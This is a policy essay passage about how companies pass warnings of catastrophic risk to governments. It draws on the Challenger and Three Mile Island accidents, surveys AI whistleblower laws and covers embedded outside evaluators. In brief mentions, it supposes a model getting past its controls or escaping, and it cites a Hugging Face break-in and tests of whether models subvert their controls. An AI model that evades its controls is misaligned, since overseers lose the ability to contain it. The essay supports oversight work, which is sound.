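Sceptics can argue that leaders either ignore warnings until it is too late or panic, so companies should leave the problem to experts. Politics makes leaders more likely to ignore warnings, because they may get no credit for preventing a catastrophe. In a study of US elections and federal disaster spending, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation.

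But leaders sometimes do prepare. In the summer of 2005 Bush read a history of the 1918 pandemic, and that November he asked Congress for US$7.1 billion to prepare for another. Most of the money was for vaccines, vaccine factories and antiviral drugs, which would be useful whenever a pandemic came, whereas Ford had to bet on one virus arriving within a year.

Other officials can overreact to a warning too, so keeping it from the head of government does not prevent overreaction. In 1976 Mathews and Sencer were surer than the evidence allowed, while Ford sought dissent. In June 2026 a treasury secretary received the call and a commerce secretary signed the order. Anthropic would have had to withdraw its models even if Trump had known nothing about it.

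The objection is strongest when a president's only options are to shut down a model used by hundreds of millions of people or to do nothing. A company that doubts the president's judgement should therefore work out a modest next step to propose before it requests a meeting.

Some leaders will ignore even that. Sending them a better note will not help much, and the case for also telling legislators becomes stronger.

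## Whether companies pass on bad news, and what protects employees who do

Before a company's warning can reach a head of government, an employee has to raise the concern and someone who can speak for the company has to decide to tell outsiders. Two American accidents followed failures in this process, and presidential commissions reconstructed both from internal papers and testimony.

### The night before the Challenger launch

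On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas through. They did not want to launch below 12°C (53°F), the coldest temperature at which the seals had flown, and the forecast for the night was well below freezing. Six months earlier, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, that a joint failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

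The evidence was incomplete, because gas had also leaked past a seal on a warm day and the engineers could not say at what temperature a seal would fail. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the advice. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30. A senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

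The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger accident, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation against launching at Marshall's urging and "to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall's managers had not told the NASA officials with the final say that the engineers had objected. One Marshall manager explained that he considered the matter settled. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

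Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol sent NASA a signed page recommending launch, so a duty to pass on the company's conclusion would not have helped. The officials needed to see the disagreement behind that conclusion. An AI company could likewise truthfully tell a government that it had reviewed a finding and judged the risk acceptable, without mentioning that some of its staff disagreed. A reporting rule should therefore require the company to include any written dissent with its report.

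The engineers could also have made a stronger case. The commission later compared all the earlier flights and found seal damage on all four with joints at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. That night's discussion had focused on the flights with damage, which hid the link to temperature.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation. He told the commission about the engineers' objections, and Thiokol then moved him to a lesser job. The company restored him after members of Congress protested.

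### Bert Dunn's memos

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. Because of a misleading instrument reading, the operators thought the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the operators found the open valve before it did any damage.

Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling at the reactor's designer, Babcock and Wilcox, saw that a similar incident at another plant might end worse. In a memo on 9 February 1978, he wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". He wanted the company to tell its customers when operators could safely cut the emergency cooling. A week later he revised his proposed instructions after discussing them with the department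 that advised the plants.

That department still worried that following the instructions could fill the cooling system completely with water and cause a different problem. In August it asked another department to settle the question, and the manager there treated the request as routine. On 28 March 1979, more than 13 months after Dunn's first memo, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators had not received his instructions, and they cut the emergency water supply. About half of the reactor's core melted. The Kemeny Commission, which President Carter appointed, found that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the supply on.

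Nobody at Babcock and Wilcox punished Dunn or told him to keep quiet, so a law against retaliation would have made no difference. A rule requiring one named person to answer him by a fixed date would have helped. Regulators were slow too. An inspector with his own worries about the Ohio plant did not get to see two members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

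### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

AI companies also used to keep concerns inside the company through exit agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked nearly US$2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press coverage. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

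In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
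- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- support open criticism
- refrain from punishing employees who go public after other routes have failed

Some companies then changed their rules. In October 2024 OpenAI published a policy on how staff can raise concerns. In its safety framework of the same month, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the framework and said it would not use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

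The letter's signatories also wanted employees to be able to speak to independent experts, which remains contentious. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

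Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, takes the researchers' side. He helps AI whistleblowers for a living, which gives him experience and a stake in the argument. The three researchers worry that the firings have made colleagues less willing to speak. That worry could be justified even if OpenAI had good grounds, because an employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong will tend to say less to everyone.

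### Four sets of protections

Suppose an engineer who trains models at a large developer in San Francisco learns that an unreleased model got past its controls in 10 of 10,000 trials. She estimates the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 5,000. Her managers have reviewed the result and decided to continue. She knows of no law that the company has broken, and she wants to write to the US president.

The Constitution gives her the right to send the letter, but it restrains the government rather than private employers. Her company can generally fire her for sending it unless she has some other protection. The table compares two state laws, a European directive and a federal bill.

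| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What the person must reasonably believe | Protected recipients outside the company | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or it has broken SB 53 | State attorney general or a "federal authority" | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees |
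| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | The employer has broken a law, or its activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies, including legislatures, agencies and executive departments | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | The information about an actual or likely breach of EU law is true | National authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office | Compensation and interim relief under national law |
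| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors, current and former | The company has broken federal law on AI, responded badly to a substantial and specific danger, or left an advanced model open to theft | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### What California protects

The engineer's first difficulty is that she may not count as a covered employee. Nobody knows how broadly courts will read the definition. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it could cover anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the few safety-team members who deal with catastrophic risks. An engineer who trains models and happens to see a test result may fall outside it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed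 eligibility.

If she is covered, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that what the company is doing creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. She does not have to prove it or turn out to be right. Her test log makes the danger fairly specific. It is harder to say whether a 1 in 5,000 chance is substantial, because the law sets no minimum probability. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 200, but the law doesn't require courts to calculate that figure. She also has to judge whether the harm could be large enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI worries that people who cannot work that out will stay silent.

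She may take a concern of this kind to the attorney general, a federal authority, her own superiors, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The president is arguably a federal authority, since he heads the executive branch. But the law does not define the term, and LawAI thinks it may not even include members of Congress. The governor of California is not on the list, so this section would not protect her if she wrote to him about a danger that breaks no law. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list either, and LawAI notes that they get no protection from retaliation themselves.

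An employee whom the law doesn't cover can instead use California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a legal violation to a government agency. SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to make a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk, and for a large developer to break its own published safety framework, so she could report either. But her report would have to be about that violation, when her real concern was the model.

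According to the text on FindLaw, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees to report what they believe in good faith to be a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. With a channel like that, Dunn would have learned within weeks that nobody had sent out his instructions.

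The channel still has two weaknesses. First, few people may know about a particular test, so managers could guess who reported it, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try to find out. Second, an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. If she honestly reports a weak suspicion and the company learns her name and fires her, she could have no claim under this section.

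The rules on proof are more favorable to employees. Once a covered employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for a court order while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would scare colleagues out of speaking up. Lawsuits are the main deterrent, because the state's penalty is at most US$10,000, which a developer with US$500 million in annual revenue takes in about every 10 minutes.

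### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, contains no whistleblower protection of its own. The state's general whistleblower law provides much of that protection and in some ways goes further than SB 53. It protects employees outside safety roles and individual contractors, and it covers reports of a danger even when no law has been broken. As LawAI points out, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough.

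If the engineer worked in New York, that law would probably protect her letter to the president. Its list of public bodies includes federal agencies and executive departments, though it does not name the president. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, which she has done. The main risk would again be that a court might not consider a 1 in 5,000 chance a "substantial" danger.

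From 1 January 2027, Illinois's AI law will create confidential reporting channels and protect employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, whereas California lets covered employees sue. An Illinois employee who lost her job for raising a concern would have to persuade the attorney general to act, or find another law to sue under.

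### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to its health and labour committee, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* showed no further action when it was last updated on 5 June 2026. Later in June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

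The bill would cover our engineer and any contractor working beside her. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. An employee who lost her job for making such a report could get it back with double her missed pay, and no contract could waive her rights or force her into private arbitration. If the Labor Department did not decide her complaint within 180 days, she could take it to a jury.

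The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is worded more narrowly than its supporters sometimes suggest. A danger counts as a violation only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to it, so a developer could argue that careful testing was an appropriate response, even if it chose not to tell the government. Adding a sentence that protects any report of the danger itself would close this gap.

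The president is also missing from the list of recipients, unless a court accepted him as an "appropriate regulatory official", but "any Member of Congress" is on it. Under the bill, the engineer's safest course would be to write to a senator and ask him to tell the president. A senator can reach the White House more easily than she can, though he might also make the finding public.

### Europe and Britain

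The EU directive covers more people than any of the American laws, including job applicants and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to reports of violations of the Act, and under the Act's timetable this has applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to an AI developer can use it to report in any official EU language, and can remain anonymous while exchanging messages with the office.

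A report must still concern an actual or likely breach of the law. Article 55 requires the engineer's company to assess and reduce systemic risks, and she could argue that it had failed to do so. If it had done both but reached a conclusion she disliked, she would have little to report. As an employee in San Francisco, she would also find it hard to enforce European employment rights, even though the AI Office could read her message.

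An employee in the EU could have better protection for telling a newspaper than for telling the prime minister, unless national law names the prime minister's office as a recipient of reports. The EU whistleblower directive protects reports to designated authorities and, in some circumstances, disclosures to the public, for example when a breach may pose an imminent danger. A private letter to a head of government usually doesn't count as either.

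British law poses another obstacle. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that somebody's health or safety "is likely to be endangered", and a tribunal held in a 2003 case that "likely" in the same provision meant more probable than not. Someone who honestly says a catastrophe is improbable may fail that test. She could argue that a model that might escape already puts people in danger, even though it probably won't escape. Members of Parliament are approved recipients of disclosures on some subjects, and a prime minister is normally an MP, but that is a weak basis for risking a career.

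New York's general law offers the best protection for a letter to the president, although it was not written with AI in mind. A legislature could make the protection clear by adding the office of the head of government to its list of recipients and stating that a danger can be substantial because it is very severe, even if it is unlikely.

### Leaks, mistaken alarms and trade secrets

Companies worry that these protections will encourage leaks. An employee who had learned how to break common encryption in 2026 could have done enormous damage by sending the method to a journalist, or even to an official with a poorly secured email account. The American protections cover reports to particular officials and give employees no general right to publish such findings. Making those reporting routes work is important because employees who have no safe way to tell an official are more likely to go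 to the press. SB 53 exempts a whistleblower's report to the attorney general from public records requests, but it does not require the attorney general to keep the report confidential. A state attorney general's office is also poorly suited to protecting a secret that foreign spies want. A secure federal recipient with technical staff would be better.

Some alarms will be mistaken, because most employees see only part of the evidence. If six companies had 5,000 employees each and one in a hundred wrote to officials every year, officials would receive 300 letters a year. A small team could read them, and many would concern the same few results. The requirement of reasonable belief excludes pure speculation, and New York's requirement to try the employer first lets colleagues correct simple mistakes. Employers have a fairer complaint about the rules on proof, because under SB 53 a company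 could have trouble dismissing an incompetent employee who had recently filed a report, unless it had kept good records of her work. This is a real burden, though a company with hundreds of millions in revenue can afford to keep such records.

The engineer's most serious legal risk comes from trade secret law. Since 2016 federal law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She suspects no violation, so if her letter described how the company trained the model, the company could sue her for taking its secrets, even if an employment law protected her job. She can reduce this risk by describing only the result and its possible consequences, which is most of what a president needs. Congress could remove the risk by extending the 2016 protection to confidential reports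 of serious danger.

Employees who only want to express a general fear can avoid these problems by not disclosing anything confidential. About a thousand workers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public letter to the US government in July 2026, according to *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026). Signing as a group gives them some safety, and a leader will probably hear of such a letter. But they asked for regulation, which they could do without revealing any test results.

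### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In late 2026 some companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. This could allow a finding to reach people outside the company without depending on managers or a lone employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator present during training might see such a problem. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound.

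Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings before publication.

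On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their controls, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. However, OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the limits on its work, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

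A second route for bad news helps even if it is unreliable. If managers passed on half of all serious findings, and evaluators independently discovered and reported 40 percent, 70 percent would get out. But evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, so the two routes are not fully independent. If staff think Korbak lost his job for talking to METR, they may tell the next evaluator less, and both routes will fail at the same time.

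It is also unclear whom an evaluator should tell. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced another partnership, acknowledged that there were as yet no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Publication is a slow way to deliver an urgent warning, and a company may ask for a delay or a redaction. An evaluator who goes straight to the government risks losing access, and perhaps her organisation's next contract. Even the federal bill might not protect her from retaliation by the AI company, because it restrains employers who pay her for her work, and she may be paid only by a nonprofit like METR.

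Companies could settle this in their contracts with evaluators. A contract could allow an evaluator to report a grave finding to a named government office within 48 hours, without the company's permission and without losing access for doing so. It could also let any employee speak to the evaluator in confidence. This would not require a new law, and an evaluator could refuse to start work until the company agreed to these terms.
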